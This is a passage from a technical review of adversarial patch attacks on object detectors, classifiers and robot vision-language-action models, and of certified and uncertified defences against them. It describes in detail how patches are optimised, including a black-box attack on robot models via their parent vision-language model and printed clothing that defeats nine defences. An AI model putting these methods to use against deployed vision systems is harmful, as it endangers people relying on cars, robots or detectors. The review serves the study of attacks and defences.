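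The smoothness penalty helped even before printing. One kind of patch reduced the detector's objectness by 33% without the penalty, by 81% with a penalty weight of 1, and by 47% with a weight of 40, which made the patch almost a single colour. Perhaps the penalty helped because fine patterns disappear when the software shrinks the picture to the detector's input size of 256 × 256.

### From the screen to the car roof

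Woo and Lee trained patches with full access to YOLOv3, a detector they had adapted to find cars in aerial photographs. They compared a patch on the roof, three strips around the car, and two strips at its sides. Training used random scaling, rotation, brightness and contrast. A second version added simulated rain, snow, fog and other weather effects. The table gives the digital results for a street seen from about 40 metres up. Its last column shows mean average precision (mAP), a standard score for how well a detector finds objects. Without patches, mAP was 56.2%.

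| Placement | Training | Objectness removed | mAP left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | No weather | 72.6% | 6.0% |
| Roof | Weather | 53.8% | 4.1% |
| Roof | None (random patch) | 29.1% | 20.0% |
| Around the car | No weather | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Around the car | Weather | 79.4% | 4.9% |
| Around the car | None (random patch) | 20.7% | 27.3% |
| Two sides | No weather | 67.4% | 10.9% |
| Two sides | Weather | 66.5% | 5.5% |
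| Two sides | None (random patch) | 15.7% | 39.7% |

For every placement, the detector's mAP was lower with patches trained with weather effects than with patches trained without them, whether or not the test images had weather effects. This supports training with weather effects, but Woo and Lee conclude from the objectness figures that doing so doesn't help and may do harm.

The physical tests used printed patches on real cars or on the ground around them, and a camera recorded more than 7,000 frames from above. On the street, the roof patch removed between 66% and 80% of the objectness, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. This was about the same as in the digital tests. The strips around the car removed 57% in one test and 25% in another, well below the 85.5% they removed digitally. In a car park filmed from 60 metres, the roof patch removed between 25% and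 79%.

The roof patch probably holds up better because it moves with the car, while a strip on the ground can shift or become misaligned. Woo and Lee stress that the best placement in digital tests was not the best in physical tests. However, the roof patch already led in the digital tests when measured by mAP, so this reversal also depends on the metric.

Several differences limit the comparison between the digital and physical results. The digital figure averages the drop for each detected car, whereas the physical one compares average scores from separate frames with and without a patch. The physical tests include no printed random patch, and in the digital tests a random roof patch alone removed 29% of the objectness. The roof patch changed shape from 200 × 160 pixels to a sheet of 1,189 × 841 mm, so printing stretched it by 13% unless part of the sheet stayed blank. The table of physical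 results cites a 2022 study by Du and co-authors, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

### Searching position, texture and size together

The aerial patches had fixed sizes and places. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, search for the position, content and size of a patch for each image, using only the detector's scores. Their attack, PatchBandit, repeats three steps:

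1. Choose a position from a grid. The attack rates each position by its distance from the object, its overlap with it, the local texture and whether it touches the border, and learns from earlier results how much each of these matters. It adds some randomness to the ratings, so that it also tries positions it knows little about.
2. Improve the content. The attack adds several random noise patterns to the patch, queries the detector once for each, and moves the patch towards the patterns that lowered the object's score most.
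3. Enlarge the patch if the score has stopped falling.

An attack succeeds if it lowers the detector's confidence in its top class by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. The drop must occur in the untransformed image, because a patch can do well on average over many transformed views and still fail on the image the camera captures.

| Detector | Growing patch | Median area | Fixed patch, 14.8% of the image | Fixed patch, 3.7% of the image |
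|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 77.5% | 8.3% | 71.1% | 48.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89.7% | 0.9% | 79.6% | 66.2% |
| YOLOS (transformer) | 59.1% | 8.3% | 55.4% | 36.0% |

The growing patch beat the large fixed one on all three detectors while usually covering less of the image. It also used more queries (a median of 1,079 versus 133 on YOLOv5), which may account for some of the difference.

Learning where to place the patch seems to contribute little. A version that did not use the four features succeeded on 78.9%, 89.6% and 61.3% of images, about the same as the full attack. This version still searched over positions, so MohajerAnsari and colleagues may be right to conclude that placement plays a key role.

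Some of the paper's numbers contradict each other. A second table gives the median for YOLOv5 as 49 queries instead of 1,079. The claimed improvement of more than a thousandfold over an earlier attack, which used 110,000 queries, is based on the lower figure. With the higher figure, the improvement is about a hundredfold. The paper also lists a confidence drop of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which can't be the average if nine in ten attacks lowered the confidence by at least 0.25. Finally, it gives success rates of 98–99% on screen and 93% in print for the original 2017 patch, but Brown and colleagues don't report those figures.

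A small physical trial also tested the attack with a printed patch on a bottle. YOLOv5 classified the bottle as a chair from the front at 40 cm and as a television at a slight angle. On two other bottles, it still detected a bottle, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but misplaced the bounding box. Under the paper's rule for digital images, these two would count as failures.

### Patches in front of robots

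Vision-language-action models (VLAs) control robots by choosing the next movement from a camera image and a written instruction. Developers usually start with an existing vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker who has only the public VLM can disrupt the VLA built from it.

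The patch covers 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or 5% of the area, and its position is random during training and testing. As in the 2017 attack, training averages over random rotations, distortions and lighting. But the attacker can't see the robot's actions, so the patch has to disturb the parent model's internal representation of the scene.

The parent model turns an image into a grid of vectors, called tokens. The first part of the attack pushes every token away from its value in the clean image, including tokens for areas the patch doesn't cover. The second part measures how strongly the tokens in a deeper layer point towards words from the instruction, such as the name of the object to pick up, and weakens that link. The strongest patches came from starting with the first part and adding the second later.

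Pang and colleagues tested three robot models in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks each. The table gives the average share of tasks completed.

| Patch in the camera view | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% | 96.6% |
| Plain grey | 48.15% | 74.35% | 94.4% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% | 94.6% |
| Trained on the parent model | 33.20% | 45.95% | 93.6% |

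For OpenVLA and UniVLA, the trained patch did clearly more damage than the controls, but random noise alone caused slightly more than half of the total drop. Without the two controls, the attack would have looked about twice as strong as it is.

The patch is also most effective when it is trained on the target's own parent model. OpenVLA completed 33.2% of its tasks with a patch trained on its parent, 43.8% with one from a model that shares its language component but not its image encoder, and 48.7% with one from a more distant model, which is practically the same as with random noise. The choice of training images mattered much less. Patches trained on photographs of real robot scenes worked about as well in the simulator as patches trained on simulated images.

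According to Pang and colleagues, the attack works best on tasks that require the robot to locate an object precisely. On those tasks, OpenVLA's success rate was 66.2% with random noise and 39.0% with the trained patch. On long tasks, the rates were 21.5% and 13.2%. The first drop is much larger in percentage points, but the relative drops are almost equal, at 41% and 39%.

The third model, π0.5, lost only three points in total, even with a separate patch for each of its two cameras. Pang and colleagues give two possible reasons. Its training changed much of the parent model, and it produces movements by refining a noisy first guess over many steps, which may smooth out the disturbance. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and random noise hardly affected π0.5 either, so it may simply cope well with a partly covered view. A patch made with full access to OpenVLA did more harm,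 lowering π0.5 to 82.9%. Pang and colleagues didn't attack π0.5 using its own gradients, so its resistance to stronger patches is unknown. They also didn't test physical robots or printed patches.

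## Certified defences: what a defender can prove about each mask shape

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper limit, because a stronger attack may lower it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation of a stated kind and size can change the prediction on a given image. Its certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which this proof holds. This is a lower limit on its accuracy under any attack of that kind and size, including attacks not yet invented.

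Frames are the easiest mask shape to prove a defence against, because the defender knows where they are. Cropping a border two pixels wide removes everything that a frame of that width can change, so the attacker can't influence the prediction. Patches and scattered pixels are much harder, because the defender doesn't know which pixels to remove.

### Scattered pixels: keeping a few at random

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) train a network to classify copies of images that keep r randomly chosen pixels and blank the rest. The defence classifies many such copies of each image and returns the class that the network predicts most often.

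Suppose the attacker changes k of the N pixels. A copy that contains none of them is the same before and after the attack, so the network's answer is the same too. There are C(N, r) ways to choose the kept pixels, and C(N − k, r) of them avoid every changed pixel. The chance that a copy includes at least one changed pixel is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(N − k, r) / C(N, r)

The attacker can influence only those copies, so an attack can change any class's share of the votes by at most Δ. If the correct class has a share p on the clean image, it keeps at least p − Δ under any attack, and it keeps its majority if p − Δ > ½.

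With 2,000 of 50,176 pixels kept, each changed pixel has about a 4% chance of appearing in a copy. The chance that at least one appears, Δ, is 0.499 for 17 changed pixels and 0.519 for 18. The certificate requires p, the share of copies that give the right answer, to exceed 0.5 + Δ. Since p can't exceed 1, the certificate can never cover more than 17 pixels, and it covers 17 only if more than 99.9% of the copies give the right answer. Comparing the top class with the runner-up doesn't raise this limit, because the attacker could lower the top class's share by Δ and raise the runner-up's by Δ. The gap between them would therefore have to exceed 2Δ, and it can't exceed 1.

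Keeping fewer pixels raises the ceiling but makes the copies harder to classify. Levine and Feizi tested three settings on 400 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, which has 76.15% accuracy without the defence:

| Pixels kept | Highest possible certificate | Clean accuracy | Median certificate, correctly classified images | Median certificate, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69 pixels | 52.75% | 63 pixels | 0 pixels |
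| 1,000 | 34 pixels | 61.00% | 33 pixels | 16 pixels |
| 2,000 | 17 pixels | 62.50% | 16 pixels | 11 pixels |

(The ceilings follow from the formula. Misclassified images count as worse than 0 in the last column.)

The medians for correctly classified images are close to the ceiling, so the counting argument limits most of these certificates, not uncertain votes. With 500 pixels kept, about a quarter of all images have a certificate of at least 63 pixels. Sparse-RS fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on most images with only 50 pixels. But the defended network misclassifies nearly half of the clean images.

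The network also has to distinguish blank pixels from black ones, so Levine and Feizi add extra colour channels. Lee and co-authors instead replaced the dropped pixels with random values, and their median ImageNet certificate covered a single channel value, compared with 16 whole pixels for Levine and Feizi.

There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so the defence estimates p from a random 11,000 per image. Its guarantee therefore holds with 95% confidence.

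On MNIST, a classifier that keeps 45 of 784 pixels has a median certificate of 8 pixels and a clean accuracy of 96.7%. The Pointwise attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool it, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. The smallest successful attack on a typical digit therefore changes between 8 and 31 pixels.

A defender can also try to certify an ordinary network without blanking any pixels. A verifier follows the whole set of allowed inputs through the network, layer by layer, and bounds the class scores. Fast verifiers need this set to be convex, but the set of images with at most k changed pixels isn't, because the average of two such images can differ from the clean one in 2k pixels. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the smallest convex set containing all these images and shows how to compute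 exact linear bounds over it.

If an attacker can change at most k pixels, such a bound for a linear function adds up the k largest effects that single pixels can have. A cruder bound lets every pixel change and adds up all the effects. If three pixels can lower the margin by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and the attacker can change only one, the first bound is 0.9 and the cruder one is 1.6. The new method made the best existing verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

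### Patches: keeping one band at a time

Copies that keep random pixels work badly against patches. A 42 × 42 patch has 1,764 pixels, and a copy that keeps 2,000 random pixels would almost certainly include some of them. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) therefore keep one band of neighbouring columns in each copy. A band that runs past the right edge continues at the left, so a picture 224 pixels wide has 224 bands, one starting at each column.

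A band b pixels wide touches a patch s pixels wide if it starts at one of the patch's s columns or at one of the b − 1 columns before it. The patch therefore touches at most s + b − 1 bands. For s = 42 and b = 25, that is 66 of the 224 bands.

The attacker can move at most 66 votes from the correct class to a rival, so a lead of more than 132 votes is safe. For example, if the vote on the clean image is 170 to 30, the worst patch makes it 104 to 96.

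Scattered pixels are far harder to certify against. Each pixel falls in 25 bands, so nine pixels spaced 25 columns apart affect all 224. Five are enough to defeat the proof, because they affect 125 bands and the correct class would need a lead of more than 250 votes, which is impossible with only 224 bands.

| Changed region | Pixels | Bands it meets, of 224 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 patch | 1,764 | 66 |
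| One full column | 224 | 25 |
| Nine pixels, 25 columns apart | 9 | 224 |
| One full row | 224 | 224 |
| Frame of width 2 | 1,776 | 224 |

The defender benefits from a patch being narrow, not just contiguous. A full row of pixels is also contiguous, but it crosses every vertical band, so the defender would need horizontal bands to contain it.

Each band keeps 25 × 224 = 5,600 pixels and has at most a 29% chance of overlapping the patch. If an attacker can change 1,764 pixels in arbitrary positions, randomised ablation can keep the risk that low only by retaining at most nine pixels per copy, too few for anyone to recognise an ImageNet photograph.

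Bands also remove the need for sampling, because the defender can classify all 224 of them, which makes the proof exact. On CIFAR-10, with 5 × 5 patches, Levine and Feizi reached 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, with 42 × 42 patches, certified accuracy fell to 13.9% and clean accuracy to 44.6%, because the network has to classify a photograph from about a ninth of its width.

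PatchGuard uses similar counting inside the network. It requires a classifier whose internal features each have a small receptive field, the area of the image that a feature depends on. If each receptive field is 17 × 17 pixels and neighbouring features lie 8 pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels wide can alter at most 6 × 6 = 36 features. The defence masks suspicious features before adding up the evidence for each class. However, small receptive fields limit accuracy, and when *PatchCleanser* appeared, no defence that relied on them had achieved much above 55% clean accuracy on ImageNet.

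### PatchCleanser: two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser hides parts of the input image, so it works with any classifier. The defender first picks a set of masks such that every possible patch lies completely inside at least one. If neighbouring masks start t pixels apart, they must be at least s + t − 1 pixels wide to cover every patch of width s. For 32 × 32 patches on a 224 × 224 image, the standard setting uses 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels in a 6 × 6 grid, each hiding about 8% of the image.

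The defence classifies 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, for each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, it keeps that mask in place and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the two-mask predictions match the first mask's prediction, the defence returns that label. If no mask passes this test, it returns the majority label.

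Suppose a patch makes a classifier call a banana a toaster. The classifier labels 33 of the 36 masked copies "toaster", two "banana" because their masks hide the patch, and one "lemon" because its mask hides half of the patch. When the defence tries each second mask on the "lemon" copy, one of them hides the whole patch and the prediction changes to "banana", so the defence rejects "lemon". The patch is already hidden in the "banana" copies, so their prediction stays "banana" whichever second mask is added. The defence therefore returns "banana", even though only two of the 36 copies received that label.

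The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. For 36 masks, that makes 630 + 36 = 666 predictions. *PatchCleanser* proves that the defence then returns the right label for every patch of the assumed size:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong label, because at least one mask hides the patch and gives the right one.
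- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round. Its first mask leaves some of the patch visible, and one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the right label.
- The defence can't fall back on a wrong majority. The right label would then be in the minority, and it would already have passed the second round.

### Why scattered pixels have no useful covering masks

The same proof would work for 50 scattered pixels if the defender had, for every possible set of 50, a mask that covered it. But a mask that hides h of the image's N pixels covers only C(h, 50) of the C(N, 50) possible sets, so the defender needs at least C(N, 50)/C(h, 50) masks, which is more than (N/h)^50. That is more than 2^50, or about 10^15, masks even if each one hides half the image, and more than 10^54 if each hides 4,096 pixels, as PatchCleanser's do.

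A small number of masks can cover every choice of 50 pixels only if each mask hides nearly the whole picture. For example, the defender could divide the picture into 51 parts and use 51 masks, each leaving a different part visible. An attacker who changes 50 pixels must leave at least one part unchanged, and the mask that shows only that part hides every changed pixel. But any two of these masks together hide the whole picture, so the two-mask certificate is impossible.

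### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still treats *PatchCleanser* (2021) as the best certified patch defence for single-label classifiers. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher certified accuracy with one round of masking. The table shows results for square patches that cover 1%, 2% or 3% of the image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (2% setting) | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
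|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| CertMask, vision transformer (as claimed) | 84.5% | 77.6% | 75.5% | 74.0% |

The vision transformer in the last two rows has 84.8% accuracy without any defence, so masking lowers its accuracy on clean images very little. Its certified accuracy with PatchCleanser falls to 46.1% for 64 × 64 pixel patches and 20.5% for 112 × 112 pixel patches, which cover a quarter of the image.

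The CertMask figures need more support before they count as proven. Lyu and colleagues show that their masks hide every possible patch exactly six times. If the predictions disagree, the defence returns a class that appears exactly six times, or the majority class if there is none. This rule can fail even when masks cover the patch. Suppose the image shows a banana, but the model predicts "toaster" under most masks. It predicts "banana" under the six masks that hide the patch and under a seventh that hides all but a sliver of it. "Banana" then has seven votes, no class has exactly six, and the defence wrongly returns "toaster".

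The claimed saving in computation is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues say that CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grows with the square of that number. But with the settings they report, their formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for a 2% patch, while PatchCleanser needs at most 666 different predictions with its 36 masks.

Other recent work weakens the guarantee to cover larger patches. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct class stays among the k highest-scoring classes. It still certifies between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples at a patch size of 96.

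### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

These accuracies are measured on clean test images with known labels. In use, the defender has only the image that arrives, which may already contain a patch. Without the true label, the defender could check whether all the two-mask predictions match the classifier's prediction on the unmasked image. But if the clean image has a certificate and a patch fools the undefended classifier, this check always fails, because the mask that hides the patch restores the right label, which differs from the unmasked prediction. PatchCleanser would still return the right label, but the defender couldn't prove that it was right.

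*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with more masks. If the image passes the two-mask check, the defence treats it as clean. Otherwise it looks for a single mask under which the prediction stays the same whichever two further masks it adds, a sign that the first mask has removed the patch. To certify the result, the predictions must agree under three further masks. The extra masks are necessary because the proof has to cover every image that differs from the incoming one by at most one patch, and the incoming image may already differ from the clean one by a patch.

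On ImageNet, MRCert reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on images with a patch 16 pixels wide, which covers about 0.5% of the picture. According to the MRCert paper, PatchCURE, a successor to PatchCleanser, fails completely on this test. MRCert's proof assumes that each incoming image is either clean or has one patch.

### What the guarantees assume and cost

A proof may not cover a patch even slightly larger than the defender assumed. In each row of PatchCleanser's masks, the first two cover columns 0 to 63 and 33 to 96, so neither fully covers a 33-pixel-wide patch that starts at column 32. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) similarly criticises PatchGuard for having no robustness to patches even slightly larger than the assumed size. Band smoothing loses its guarantee more gradually, because each extra column of patch width raises the required lead by only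 two votes.

Overestimating the patch's size is the safe choice. If the defender assumes a patch has up to four times its real area, PatchCleanser's clean accuracy barely changes and its certified accuracy falls gradually.

The defender must also assume the shape and number of patches. PatchCleanser certified 68.2% of 500 ImageNet images against one square patch covering 1% of the picture. This fell to 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area, from a full row to a square. PatchCleanser certified 45.8% against two square patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

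To certify against two patches, the classifier has to be right under every combination of up to four masks, and a set of 36 masks has 66,711 such combinations. STROKE draws 21 strokes at its 1% setting, so certifying against it would require correct predictions under every combination of up to 42 masks. The set has only 36, so this includes applying all of them at once, which hides the whole picture.

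PatchCleanser is also slow, taking about 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image with 36 masks. With fewer, larger masks it takes 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy against a 2% patch drops from 62.2% to 44.3%. Certification takes even longer, though the defender can do it in advance on a test set.

Masks can also hide what the classifier needs. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, and without them the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With the smaller of the two networks tested, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

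They then trained the classifiers on signs with two of the defence's own masks applied, choosing central masks more often. This raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for the smaller network and 60.0% for a ResNet-50. On the ResNet-50, the defence's clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

Any training that hides regions of the image might produce part of this gain. *PatchCleanser* fine-tuned its models with Cutout, which blanks random squares, and Saxena and colleagues didn't test a classifier trained that way. Their results do show that the same proof can give an almost useless certificate if the classifier is unsuitable.

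### Defences without a proof

Many defences guarantee less but need fewer assumptions about the attack. Some disturb the scores that a black-box attacker relies on, and others try to detect attacked images.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests incoming images in batches. It compares the network's internal features for each batch with those for a set of clean images, measuring how widely the features spread and how they react to added noise. To set the alarm threshold, it shuffles the two sets together many times and measures how large the difference becomes by chance. This controls the rate of false alarms on clean batches drawn from the same source as the clean set.

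USAD detected nearly every attack that could change each value by up to 4/255 when it was given batches of ten attacked images. An earlier statistic for comparing the two sets of features flagged 91% of batches of 100 attacked images, but only 59% of batches of 20. These are dense attacks, so the results don't show how well USAD would detect a sparse attack such as Sparse-PGD. An alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't recover any correct labels. Harmless changes, such as a new type of picture, may also trigger it.

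Patch defences without a proof have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Local gradient smoothing, for example, weakens the parts of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Chiang and co-authors reduced its ImageNet accuracy to 14% with patches of 42 × 42 pixels.

In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) attacked nine defences at once for object detectors, here used to find people. The defences included gradient smoothing, adversarial training and a model trained to find and remove patches. They first tested the effect of patch size on a defence that limits unusually strong internal features. Against ordinary patches, this defence raised the detector's average precision from 37% to above 53%. When they made the patches 1.5 times as wide and optimised them against the defence, it no longer helped.

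People don't normally carry boards that large, so Zhang and colleagues printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers. They optimised it against several defended versions of Faster R-CNN together, using a 3D model of a person seen from many angles. Two people then wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera. The undefended detector missed them in 96.06% of the frames, and each of the nine defended versions missed them in more than 64%.

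The test involved only two wearers, and this set of clothes targeted only one type of detector. It also provides no direct evidence about PatchCleanser, which protects classifiers and wasn't among the nine defences tested. But the clothes cover most of the wearer's body, and no patch certificate applies to a change larger than the defender assumed.
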